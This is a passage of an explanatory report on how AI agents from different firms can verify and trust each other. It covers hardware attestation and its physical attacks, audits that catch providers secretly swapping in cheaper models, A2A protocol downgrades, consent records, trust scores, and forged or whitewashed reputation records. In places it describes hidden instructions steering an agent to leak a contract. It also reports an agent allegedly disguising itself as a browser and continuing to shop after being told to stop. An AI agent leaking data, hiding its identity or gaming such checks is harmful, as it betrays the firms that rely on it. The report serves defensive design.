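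If A gives each of the four premises a probability of 99 per cent and treats them as independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.99⁴, or 0.9606. A needs a *p* of 50/52, or 0.9615, for the contract. B might behave well even if a premise fails, so 0.9606 is a lower bound on *p*, but a 1 per cent doubt about each premise is enough to put that bound below what A needs.

Attestation is better suited to checking limits on an agent than to predicting what the agent will do. A can more easily verify that the contract will stay private than that the translation will be accurate. Suppose the language model runs inside a sealed environment, where a small measured program blocks every connection except the one to A and erases the text afterwards. A hidden instruction could still spoil the translation, but it could not send the contract to anyone else. A then relies on a few thousand lines of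 code that reviewers can read, instead of on the behaviour of a language model.

Sealing off the environment an agent runs in need not slow its model much. Processors and some of Nvidia's recent graphics chips offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that the rest of the machine should be unable to read or alter. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one such graphics chip with the protection on and off. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced total output by less than 3 per cent and raised the wait for the first piece of text from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, it reduced output by about 15 per cent. Trust in what the agent is running then depends on whether the measurement of its software is genuine.

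### Physical attacks and the makers' replies

Two academic teams published three attacks on these protections in 2025: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the server. The latest, TEE.fail, works on servers with current memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers obtained secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can also use such keys to undermine attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips and make unprotected AI workloads appear protected.

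The forged evidence passes the normal checks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements, which verified at Intel's highest trust level. A verifier that accepts any genuine chip from a maker can't distinguish the forgery from a real report. The forger doesn't need to run B on the machine that the key came from.

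In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that such physical attacks fall outside what its technology should withstand. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigations. But this boundary is partly a choice, since in December 2025 AMD released fixes for a different attack that also needs physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes these fixes as extra protection beyond the threat model.

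The makers' position is reasonable for a company that rents servers in a guarded data centre and worries about other tenants, but much less so for strangers. If B runs on a server in firm Y's own basement, Y has unsupervised physical access to the machine, and Y is the party A has reason to fear. Birkholz and colleagues had already warned that physical possession makes several attacks possible, and that a verifier may therefore trust devices on its own premises but not devices that others own.

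If B runs at a large cloud company instead, Y's staff have no physical access to the server, but the cloud company's staff do. Some attacks don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware describes a flaw called Fabricked, presented at a 2026 security conference, that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports, and the method succeeded every time. Attestation is therefore most useful to A when whoever keeps the machine has no reason to help Y cheat, and A has to establish that in some other way.

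### The chip maker as a root of trust

Every chain of checks in hardware attestation ends at the chip maker's key. The maker certifies which chips are genuine, and someone who broke into its factory systems could obtain certificates for fake ones. Cai and colleagues write that attestation moves trust from the provider's honesty to the integrity of the hardware manufacturer.

Remote attestation is more centralized than signed credentials need to be. Firm X can choose among many credential issuers and quickly stop trusting any of them. Only a handful of companies make server chips with these features, and if X stops trusting one, it also loses every counterparty that bought that company's hardware. X can narrow its trust by listing the keys of particular machines instead of accepting all of a maker's chips. That works for a partner whose data centre X has visited, but not for B, which X doesn't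 know.

### Auditing the model from its answers

Many agents do not run a language model themselves. B may be a small program that sends each contract to a model provider over the internet, in which case even perfect evidence about B's machine would not show which model translated the contract. The provider has a motive to cheat by substituting a model that costs less to run, such as a smaller model or a quantised copy, whose weights have been rounded more coarsely to take up less memory.

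Cai and colleagues tested the available software checks against a provider trying to avoid detection, and most of the checks failed. Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from each version could not tell a model from its quantised copy, and were right about half the time. When asked what they were, models gave at best the name of their family, and a hidden instruction could change that answer. Benchmark scores hardly differed. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 per cent on a general knowledge test, and its quantised copy scored 77.8. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. A statistical comparison of answers could catch some complete swaps in larger models, but if the provider swapped only a fifth of the answers, the test flagged it about as often as it would an honest provider.

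The probabilities that a model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) gave a much stronger signal. Even small changes to the model's weights shift these probabilities, but so do differences in hardware and software. Few providers reveal all of the probabilities.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published in October, manage with the text alone, provided the auditor has a copy of the claimed model. The auditor's copy reads each answer and computes how improbable each token was, measured as surprise, the negative logarithm of its probability. It also computes how much surprise a typical answer would contain at the same points. Each answer then gets a score:

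*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If the copy expects a total surprise of 40 with a standard deviation of 5, an answer with a total of 58 scores 3.6.

Honest providers also produce unexpected text, because they use different settings. The most important setting is temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Such settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor looks for the temperature at which the batch's scores add up to nearly zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, because a substitute model tends to leave a few answers that are improbable at any temperature. To set a limit on this count, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations and picks a number that an honest provider would exceed in at most 5 per cent of audits under each configuration.

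The team built test cases by mixing real answers from cheaper models with answers from the claimed one. The table gives the share of audits that caught a provider swapping one answer in ten, with 200 requests per audit:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
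| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B | 89% | 100% |

Doubling the number of requests raised the rates of 33, 42 and 69 per cent to 62, 71 and 93 per cent, while the 0 per cent rate didn't change. With long answers, the audit almost never caught the previous Qwen release from its developer's platform, even when the provider swapped it in for a quarter of the answers. Two earlier text-only tests, calibrated in the same way, caught none of the swaps that the team tried with short answers when one answer in ten was swapped.

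False alarms were rare across 26 ordinary honest services, with a rate below 1 per cent at 23 of them and no higher than 6.9 per cent at any. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and used two to eight minutes on one graphics chip. The audit is poor at detecting quantised copies because the configurations it treats as ordinary include some with coarser weights. Qwen services with heavily rounded weights passed nearly every audit.

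Agent A could not run this audit on B itself, because B adds a prompt to everything and A cannot see it. One service in the study openly adds its own hidden prompt, and the audit flagged it in 79 per cent of trials with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. Firm Y could run the audit, because it knows exactly what it sent to the provider. A would then have to trust Y's report of the result or ask for a credential from an auditor that had access to Y's account.

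### Running the model again, or proving that it ran

If B or its provider cooperates, an auditor can check individual jobs by re-execution. The provider records the full input and output, and the auditor feeds both to its own copy of the model to check that the answer's tokens were likely. This works better than generating a new answer and comparing the two texts. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several services with randomness switched off, the answers never exactly matched those of their own copy, probably because hardware and software round numbers differently. Mei and colleagues point to methods such as TOPLOC and DiFR, which use the provider's cooperation to allow for these rounding differences.

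Re-running a job takes little time when the auditor already has the weights and a suitable chip. Scoring in API-TAIL, which involves much the same work, takes two to eight minutes for 200 answers, or 0.6 to 2.4 seconds each. The auditor can also check a random sample. If it re-runs 5 per cent of jobs, it has only a 5 per cent chance of catching a provider that cheats once, but a 92 per cent chance of catching one that cheats on 50 jobs. The drawback for a confidential contract is that the auditor has to read it too. If the model's owner keeps the weights secret, only the owner can re-run the model.

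A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems. The provider first publishes a commitment, a hash-like string that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer it sends a mathematical proof that the committed model produced that answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or relying on a chip maker, and some versions also hide the input. Cai and colleagues consider the overhead substantial for large models. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported just under 15 minutes to prove one inference by a 13-billion-parameter model. API-TAIL's scoring took a few seconds at most for models more than twice that size. The zkLLM figure is two years old and current systems may be faster, but if proofs still take anywhere near that long, they would suit an occasional valuable decision better than routine work.

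Both methods establish how an answer came about, but neither can show whether firm Y kept a copy of the contract.

### Program equilibrium

Game theory offers a reason for agents to inspect each other's programs. Suppose A and B each hold a confidential document belonging to the other. If both keep quiet, each gains 2. If both leak, each gets 0. If only one leaks, the leaker gains 3 and the other loses 1. Each agent does better by leaking, whatever the other does (3 instead of 2, or 0 instead of −1), so in a single encounter both leak, as in any prisoner's dilemma. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that can read the other's program before it moves. Suppose both players submit the program "if the other program is identical to me, keep quiet; otherwise leak". Both then keep quiet and gain 2. If one player submits a different program, the other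 player's program leaks, and the one who switched gets at most 0. Cooperation is therefore stable without a shared history or anyone to punish a leak.

Attestation could let agents compare programs by their hashes, since two programs with the same hash are for practical purposes identical. For Tennenholtz's result to apply, the attestation would have to cover everything that determines an agent's move, including the weights, the prompt and any live instructions from the operator. Each agent would need evidence about the other before either moved, and neither operator could be free to change its program afterwards. The measured program would also need complete control of the document, because a promise by B gives little assurance if firm Y can leak the document from another computer.

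Requiring identical programs is a further obstacle. A buys translations and B sells them, so their software differs, and even two copies of the same agent would fail the comparison if a single character changed in one of them. The firms could instead have both agents run the same small module and give it sole control of the exchanged documents. The module could be short enough to measure in full and simple enough for both firms to read. It would still have to run on hardware from which neither firm could extract the signing key.

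## Version mismatches and rejection policies

Agents built by different firms are almost never identical, so each needs a rule about which differences to tolerate. That rule belongs to its rejection policy, which determines when the agent refuses, limits or ends contact with a counterparty. Agents can differ in their protocol, in the policy they have accepted, or in whether the software they declare is the software they run:

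| Mismatch | Example | How A finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | A writes messages in the format of A2A 1.0, and B understands only 0.3 | B's card lists only 0.3, or B returns an error |
| Accepted policy | A accepted terms under which B deletes documents after a day, and firm Y has since changed this to 30 days | A compares the terms it accepted with the current ones |
| Declared and running software | B's card gives version 4.2 of the agent, and the machine runs 4.3 | A needs attestation or an audit |

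Honest agents can discover a protocol or policy mismatch by comparing what they declare. This doesn't work for a software mismatch, because the declaration itself is wrong. An A2A card has a field for the agent's own version, separate from the protocol version, but pkg.go.dev's *a2a* (2026), the documentation of A2A's software kit for Go, leaves the format of that field to the operator. Firm Y can replace B's language model without changing the version number.

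### Choosing a version of A2A

Version 1.0 of A2A, which its developers froze on 12 March 2026, broke programs written for 0.3. Ghumare explains that an old program looks for a single address on the card, but 1.0 has a list. The old program also checks for the status "working", but 1.0 uses "TASK_STATE_WORKING".

B's card lists B's addresses in order of preference, each with a protocol version, and A chooses the first one it can use. A then states the version in a header of every request, for example `A2A-Version: 1.0`. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires B to follow the rules of that version or return a VersionNotSupportedError. Only the first two parts of the version number matter, so a correction numbered 1.0.1 still counts as version 1.0.

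If the header is missing, B must assume version 0.3. This lets older clients, which don't send the header, keep working. But an up-to-date client also looks like an old one if its developer forgot the header. Clix, a software vendor, warns customers that its service will read such requests by the old rules.

B can avoid rejecting callers by serving both versions. Its card then lists each address twice, once for 1.0 and once for 0.3, and the software kits include a compatibility mode that handles the old format. An operator who doesn't serve both can at least return a helpful error. A draft of the Model Context Protocol, a format for connecting agents to tools and data, requires the refusing side to list the versions it supports so the caller can try again with one of them.

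### Downgrade attacks

Retrying with an older version is convenient, but an attacker can exploit it. In a downgrade attack, an attacker positioned between two parties makes them use an old, weak version of a protocol even though both support a better one. The best-documented cases concern TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and its predecessor SSL.

In SSL 2.0, released in 1995, the browser sent the server an unprotected list of the encryption methods it supported. An attacker relaying the messages could delete the strong methods, and the server would pick a weak one. SSL 3.0 fixed this a year later. Each side ended the opening exchange by sending a keyed hash of all the messages it had seen, so both would notice if one had been altered.

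Browser makers then weakened this protection. Some faulty servers dropped the connection when a browser offered a version they didn't recognize, so browsers responded to dropped connections by retrying with an older version. An attacker only had to interrupt a few connections to make the browser fall back to SSL 3.0. In 2014, Google researchers published POODLE, an attack that forced this fallback and then exploited a flaw in SSL 3.0 to recover login cookies, using an average of 256 requests per byte. SSL 3.0 was 18 years old and hardly anyone needed it, but most browsers and many servers still accepted it.

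In response, browser makers switched off SSL 3.0, and the IETF standardised a marker that a browser adds when it retries a connection with an older version. A server that supports a newer version refuses the connection when it receives the marker, because the browser should not have needed to retry.

In 2015, another attack, Logjam, showed that a keyed hash at the end of the exchange doesn't always prevent tampering. The go-between made the server use deliberately weak keys, left over from American export rules of the 1990s, and could forge the hash if it broke those keys quickly enough. TLS 1.3, from 2018, therefore has the server sign the whole opening exchange with its long-term key. When a server that supports 1.3 receives a request for an older version, it also puts a fixed code in the random number it sends, so that a newer browser can detect that someone has interfered.

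A2A agents face a similar risk if they accept unsigned cards. Someone who controls the catalogue where A finds B's card could delete the entries for 1.0, and A would choose 0.3. According to Ghumare, version 0.3 introduced card signatures, but only 1.0 specified exactly how to produce and check them, so A could lose a reliable signature check. Signing the card prevents the deletion, but the attacker could still serve a genuine card that B signed last year, when it offered only 0.3, because the card format has no expiry date. To guard against this, A could remember the highest version B has ever offered and treat a lower one as suspicious.

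The A2A specification advises clients that need the latest features not to fall back automatically to an older version, though its stated reason is that they could lose functions without noticing. AG-UI, a draft protocol between agents and user interfaces, has each side declare its own version instead of repeating the other's, which makes a downgrade visible. As with SSL 2.0, this works only if nobody can alter the declarations in transit.

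### What strictness costs

Agents could avoid downgrades altogether by dealing only with counterparties that use the same version. But this rule would cut off many honest agents during an upgrade. Let *u* be the share of a large federation's members that have upgraded. Two randomly chosen members have both upgraded with probability *u*², and neither has with probability (1 − *u*)². The share of pairs that can talk is therefore

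*u*² + (1 − *u*)²

| Share upgraded | Pairs that can talk | Members an upgraded agent can reach | Members an old agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 98% | 99% | 1% |

The first members to upgrade lose the most reach. When 10 per cent of members have upgraded, an agent that upgrades goes from reaching 90 per cent of the federation to reaching 10 per cent, so every agent on the old version has good reason to wait. Once more than half have upgraded, upgrading increases an agent's reach, and the remaining members hurry to follow.

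If upgraded agents also accept the previous version, every pair can talk at any value of *u*. The benefit is smaller when more than two versions are in use. If half of the members run version 3, 40 per cent run version 2 and 10 per cent run version 1, then 42 per cent of pairs can talk under the strict rule (0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1²). If everyone also accepts the version before their own, only pairs of versions 3 and 1 fail, so 90 per cent can talk (1 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.1). These figures assume random pairing, but real dealings aren't random, so the version run by a single marketplace that everyone uses can matter more than the versions run by hundreds of small members.

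MuleSoft's *Agent Network Best Practices*, a guide for users of its software for connecting agents, required agent cards to use A2A 0.3 and warned against both older and newer versions. An agent that had moved entirely to 1.0 would therefore have failed this rule.

Accepting the previous version removes the penalty for upgrading, but it also removes most of the pressure to upgrade and leaves the old version's flaws exploitable. A federation can limit both problems by announcing when it will stop accepting the old version, with enough notice for the tools its members depend on to support the new one. A2A's JavaScript kit reached general availability for 1.0 on 22 July, more than four months after the developers froze the specification, so a three-month deadline would have shut out operators who were waiting for it. Firm X could also vary the rule with the stakes by having A accept 0.3 for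 menus but require 1.0 for contracts.

### Consent to every clause

A shared protocol version does not settle the terms of a deal, because A2A's card format has no field for them. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes an extension to fill this gap, the Agent Consent and Adherence Protocol (ACAP). Kadaboina had earlier built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each human user had accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen, so the records proved that users had accepted the terms but not that they had read them.

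Under ACAP, firm Y publishes its terms as a list of clauses, each a permission, a prohibition or an obligation. The document has a version number and a hash. Every clause has an identifier of its own, and if Y changes the meaning of a clause, it must give it a new one. The agents then proceed as follows:

1. A fetches the document and checks that its hash is correct.
2. A writes a consent record with an entry for every clause, which states whether A understood the clause and whether it disputes it.
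3. B checks that no clause is missing and that the hash in the record matches the current document.
4. Before each action, A records which clause it consulted, what it decided and why.

A can accept some clauses and dispute others. For example, if A disputes the clause that lets B keep documents for 30 days, B must block the services that clause governs, but A can still use the rest.

Consent becomes "stale" when Y publishes a new version of its terms, and A can't call B again until it has consented to the new version. The stable identifiers let A find the clauses that changed. Consent can also become stale when A changes, because a new model may interpret a clause differently from the model that accepted it. Each consent record therefore contains a fingerprint, a hash of A's model name, tools, prompt and settings. If any of these change, A must reconsider every clause.

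Kadaboina tested the rules with a program that explores every state a small system can reach, with up to three policy versions and two changes to the caller. It found no sequence in which a caller used a service without valid consent, but this doesn't prove the same for larger systems. He also built a demonstration with two agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash and a policy of three prohibitions. The caller accepted all three, refused its own request to analyse customers' behaviour for profiling, and went ahead with a statistical analysis. Checking the records took microseconds, not counting network delays and signatures. Reading the clauses took much longer because each needed a call to the language model.

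ACAP is of limited use between strangers because it relies on the caller's honesty. A malicious agent can claim to have understood a prohibition and then violate it, and B cannot verify A's fingerprint. Kadaboina replies that a signed admission would make it easier to prove the violation was in bad faith, which helps if the injured party can go to court. The records also cover only the caller's conduct, so they would not show whether B deleted firm X's contract. Kadaboina reports no deployment other than his own demonstration. He expects the first deployments to connect agents within a single organisation's trust boundary and leaves stronger attackers to later work.

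A matching hash also proves only that both agents have the same text. A may think that "delete within a day" includes backups, while B may think it doesn't. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 agent protocols and found that most had little support for clarifying what a message means. In its example, an agent told to book a flight to Springfield has no standard way to ask which one.

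### Microsoft's rule for two sets of policies

Firm X has its own rules, which apply alongside Y's terms. Microsoft's *ADR 0008* (2026), a design document for its agent governance toolkit, proposes allowing an action only if both sides' policies permit it. If X permits A to send contracts to translators in the EU, and Y permits B to accept contracts from anyone, B may translate X's contract in Dublin but not in Singapore.

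B, the service being called, checks whether both sides agree. A can attach a signed statement of X's limits, which B compares with Y's policy. This lets Y avoid publishing its full policy, but X must rely on B to apply X's limits honestly, so A should check whatever it can before it sends anything.

Y publishes a summary of its policy with a version number and a minimum version. A may keep a copy, by default for five minutes. What happens next depends on the direction of the change:

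- If Y tightens its policy, say by refusing medical documents, it raises the minimum version at once. A's next request fails with the web error 412, "Precondition Failed", which forces A to fetch the new summary. Work already under way may finish.
- If Y loosens its policy, it leaves the minimum alone. A finds out when its copy expires, so for a few minutes it may refrain from something that Y now allows.

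Microsoft argues that late news of a new permission is inconvenient, but late news of a prohibition is dangerous. That holds for the party that owns the policy, but the reverse can be true for its counterparty. If Y starts to process documents in Singapore as well as Dublin, it has removed a restriction on itself, so the update may be delayed. For up to five minutes, A could send a contract believing that it will stay in the EU. The signed statement of X's limits covers this case because it can name the permitted countries. But it has no field for how long B may keep a document, so A could still send one before learning that the period had changed from one day to 30. It would be safer to apply at once any change that makes either side worse off.

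Trust does not pass from one firm to the next by default. Even if firm X has an agreement with firm Y, and Y has one with firm Z, Y's agent may not bring in Z's agent on X's behalf unless X and Z both consent to an exception. The exception can span at most two links, and it gives Z's side only the lowest level of trust on the chain. Microsoft acknowledges that separate agreements between every two firms don't scale to large open networks. A network of 1,000 firms would need 499,500 agreements to cover every pair.

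The document's status is "proposed", and Microsoft lists its implementation as future work. ACAP and Microsoft's rule are therefore designs, whereas A2A's version header is part of a released protocol.

### When B gets a new model

Agents often change their models, so it is unclear how far an old record still applies. Suppose B has translated 300 contracts without a known leak, and this record has raised A's estimate *p* from 0.90 to 0.97. Firm Y then switches B to a new language model. Part of the record is evidence about firm Y, which is no more likely to sell documents than before. The rest is evidence about the old model, such as how well it resisted hidden instructions, and the new model may be worse at this.

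If A is certain that the change makes no difference, *p* remains at 0.97. If A thinks the record has become worthless, *p* returns to 0.90. With a probability *r* that the record still applies, A's estimate is

*p* = 0.97*r* + 0.90(1 − *r*)

A needs about 0.9615 for the contract, so *r* has to be at least 0.88. A small correction to B's prompt might meet that standard. Switching B to a model from a different company probably would not, and in that case A should give B less sensitive work until the new version has a record of its own.

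When Y updates B, a reasonable compromise is to carry bad reports over in full and discount good ones according to the size of the change. If every update erased B's record, Y would have a reason to postpone security fixes, and an operator with a bad record could escape it by releasing a new version. If records carried over in full, Y could earn a good one with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. Under the compromise, reports would need to state which version of B they concern, and A would need some way to detect an undeclared change.

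ACAP keeps the history of consent with the organisation behind the agent, so a new copy of the agent inherits it, but a new model must read the terms again. Any change to the fingerprint triggers this rereading, even a minor edit to the prompt. Kadaboina leaves open how to recognise the changes that matter.

### From a warning to a refusal

When B fails a check, A can flag the problem to a human and carry on, limit what it shares, quarantine B for a time, or refuse to deal with B at all. A quarantine suits faults that are likely to be temporary.

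Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification from the same toolkit, turns these options into tiers. Every agent has a score from 0 to 1,000:

| Tier | Score | Default treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Verified partner | 900 and above | Full communication |
| Trusted | 700–899 | Full communication |
| Standard | 500–699 | Restricted |
| Probationary | 300–499 | Denied |
| Untrusted | Below 300 | Denied |

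A new agent starts with a score of 500, but the default minimum for accepting a counterparty is 700. In the draft's example, an honest newcomer with a valid signature therefore fails the check. It can be accepted only if someone sets a lower minimum for it or it somehow improves its score.

The score is a weighted average: policy compliance and security count for 25 per cent each, output quality for 20 per cent, and efficiency and cooperation for 15 per cent each. High marks in one area can make up for very low marks in another. If each area is marked out of 1,000, an agent with zero for security and full marks for everything else scores 750 and counts as trusted. For a confidential contract, A would do better to require a minimum security score.

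AgentMesh also relies on a central party. An agent must ignore the score a counterparty claims for itself and use the one in a registry, and it must reject any agent the registry doesn't list. Whoever runs the registry therefore decides who can take part.

The quarantine is automatic. An agent that makes more than 100 calls in a minute, fails 20 times in a row or tries ten things it isn't allowed to do loses all contact for 15 minutes. Afterwards, its counts of failures and forbidden attempts return to zero. The quarantine contains a program stuck in a loop, but a patient attacker could make ten forbidden attempts, wait 15 minutes and start again, making nearly 960 attempts a day. Quarantines that grow longer with each offence would be more effective.

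A policy also has to cover checks that cannot be completed, for instance because the issuer's revocation list is offline. An agent that proceeds anyway fails open, and one that refuses fails closed. AgentMesh requires agents to fail closed, and it treats an expired challenge, a timeout or an unreadable date as grounds for rejection. Its own list contains two exceptions: messages in an unknown combination of protocols pass through untranslated, and a request without an identity header is treated as coming from "anonymous".

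A's usual threshold can help it decide which to do. If *p* is 0.98 without the check, A should go ahead, because it gains 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 50 = 0.96, or €960, on average. At *p* = 0.90, it should refuse. But this assumes that the failure isn't evidence about B. Suppose the check fails 5 per cent of the time with honest agents, while a dishonest agent can make it fail every time. A failure then cuts the odds that B is honest from 49 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1, far below the 25 to 1 that A needs. Failing open is reasonable only when the counterparty can't cause the failure. Browser makers overlooked this when they retried with SSL 3.0.

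A must also decide how much to tell an agent it refuses. An honest operator needs to know what to fix, but a detailed answer helps an attacker find the limits of the policy. If A told B that its score was 500 and the minimum was 700, B's operator would know how much reputation to fake. Microsoft's rule for two sets of policies gives only a general reason, such as which side's policy forbade the action, and a reference number that the operators can use to find the event in their logs and discuss it privately. A2A similarly advises agents not to reveal whether a task doesn't exist or the caller lacks permission to see it. Supported protocol versions don't need to be hidden, since B publishes them on its card anyway.

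### Businesses that turn agents away

Some businesses refuse all outside agents, regardless of what an individual agent could prove about itself. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon alleged that the agent passed itself off as an ordinary Chrome browser and continued to shop after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. Amazon said publicly that such agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to deal with them. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. Amazon has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out, because it sells advertising to people who browse its shop and has its own shopping assistant.

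A site can refuse agents in this way only if it can recognise them. Many websites publish a file called robots.txt, which asks automated visitors to stay away from certain pages but cannot enforce this. Kadaboina cites a survey of 30 deployed agents in which only six operators stated that their crawlers respect the file, and 16 made no clear statement. A shop that blocks every agent that identifies itself turns away the honest ones first and gives the others a reason to pose as people. Offering identified agents even limited access, such as looking up prices but not buying, would give operators a reason to identify their agents.

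## Reputation records and how they are forged

A business that admits outside agents learns how they behave and can add a report to their reputation records. From these records, A can learn what happened to earlier customers' documents, which it can't learn from credentials or attestation. But anyone with a key can sign a report, so A has to work out which reports describe real dealings.

### What a report has to contain

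Suppose A finds an entry that rates B at 100 out of 100, signed with a key A has never seen. The writer may be a satisfied customer, firm Y, or someone who has never dealt with B. A can use the entry as evidence only if it can tell who wrote it, which job it concerns, and what proves the job took place.

A needs to know who wrote each report because ten reports from one customer are less informative than ten from different customers, and ten from firm Y are worth nothing. A also needs to know what the job was, because good work on restaurant menus is weak evidence about contracts. A report should therefore give the date, the type of work, roughly what was at stake and which version of B did the job. Otherwise Y could collect praise for 100 harmless jobs and then sell the first valuable document it receives.

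A receipt with two signatures can prove that the job took place. B signs the hash of the document when it accepts the job, and the customer signs the same receipt when it writes the report. A stranger then can't report on a job that B never accepted. B has to sign before it receives the document, because it would have no reason to sign for a customer it had just cheated. The receipt still doesn't show that B and the customer have different owners, so Firm Y can create another key, pose as its own customer and provide both signatures.

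### How many clean reports A needs

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to turn reports into a probability:

*p* = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

This estimate is correct if A starts by treating every rate of good conduct from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With no reports, *p* is 1/2. Ten clean reports give 11/12, or about 0.92. With 24, *p* is 25/26, which equals A's bar of 50/52, so A would break even on average. The 25th clean report raises *p* to 26/27, about 0.963, so A can send the contract.

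Under this rule, B needs 50 good reports if it has one bad report, and 75 if it has two. It needs fewer if A starts with a higher estimate of *p*. For example, if A puts *p* at 0.9 before reading any reports, it can act as though it had seen nine good outcomes and one bad one, instead of the rule's one of each. B then needs only 17 good reports, provided it has no bad ones.

The rule is less reliable for leaks because customers miss many of them. Suppose an agent leaks one contract in ten and customers discover one leak in five. Only one job in 50 then leads to a bad report. The agent's true *p* is 0.9, well below A's bar, but it has a 0.98²⁵, or about 60 per cent, chance of collecting 25 clean reports in a row.

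### Silence and retaliation on eBay

The rule also assumes that customers report bad jobs as readily as good ones, which did not seem to be true on the auction site eBay. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) analysed sales from 1999 and found that about half of the buyers left a report, and 99.1 per cent of those reports were positive. Buyers and sellers rated each other at the time, and the two ratings from the same sale tended to match. Resnick and Zeckhauser took this as a sign that traders returned favours and retaliated for complaints, which would give unhappy buyers a good reason to say nothing.

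In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied the effect in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, using anonymous ratings that sellers had never been able to retaliate against. A rise in these ratings would therefore reflect better service, not just less fear of retaliation among buyers. The ratings rose after the change, while sellers left the market no faster than before. The economists concluded that existing sellers had started to behave better.

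*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2013) tested ways to make retaliation harder in laboratory markets. One was to hide each side's report until both had written theirs, and reputations became more accurate. Two agents could get the same effect without a platform by adding a random number to each report, exchanging hashes of the results, and then revealing the texts.

This would not help with customers who never file reports. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) proposed dividing a seller's positive reports by all of its sales, because unhappy buyers often leave without reporting. By that measure, 25 clean reports from 30 jobs are much better than 25 from 500. eBay knows how many sales each seller has made, but among independent agents, perhaps only firm Y knows how many jobs B has done.

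### Whitewashing and the cost of cheap names

An operator can also escape bad reports by replacing the name they are attached to with a new one, which is called whitewashing. If B has 25 good reports and one bad one, it needs 25 more good ones to meet A's threshold, the same number it would need under a new name. After a second bad report it needs 50 more, so starting again under a new name is quicker. As long as new names are free, bad reports can't leave B worse off than a stranger.

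An agent can protect itself against cheats who change names by treating strangers badly. Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, a large population repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen partners. Newcomers replace players who leave, anyone can take a new name for free, and players occasionally cheat by mistake. If everyone welcomed newcomers, a player could cheat, change names and be welcome again. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating while established players take advantage of them. A cheat who changes names then has to go through this again. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable convention achieves significantly more cooperation.

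The dues can be large. In the earlier example, being caught leaking a contract had to cost firm Y more than €50,000. If losing B's name is the only penalty and a new name needs 25 jobs to earn a record, Y must lose about €2,000 on each of those jobs, and so must every honest newcomer.

To spare newcomers, Friedman and Resnick considered charging an entry fee or giving each agent one free name that it cannot replace. Both approaches have the same drawbacks here as against Sybil identities.

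In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues used a field experiment to measure how much a seller loses by being new. An established seller offered matched pairs of lots of vintage postcards, one under his usual name and the other under new names he also ran. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1 per cent more under his usual name. Because the same person supplied both lots, the difference came from the name and its record. In a smaller experiment, the team compared new sellers with and without one or two negative reports and found no difference in what buyers would pay.

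Postcards are cheap, and buyers might check a seller's record more carefully before handing over something valuable. But a discount of 8.1 per cent over 25 jobs would not protect firm X. If B charges €1,000 per job, the discount costs Y about €2,000, far less than the €50,000 needed to deter a leak.

### Language models as buyers

The eBay buyers were people, but experiments with language models suggest that a record's effect also depends heavily on which model reads it. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a game in which an agent can give part of its money to another, and the recipient gets double that amount. Agents could see how their partner had recently treated others. After each of ten generations, the richer half stayed and new agents replaced the rest. Although all three models tested had the same information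 about past conduct, groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and ended up much richer than groups running Gemini 1.5 Flash, and GPT-4o did worst.

In *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let agents gossip about each other and cut ties with those they distrusted. Cooperation lasted longer with gossip than without it, and the agents isolated exploiters. They also preferred to pass on good news, so a record built from their gossip would have gaps much like those in eBay's records.

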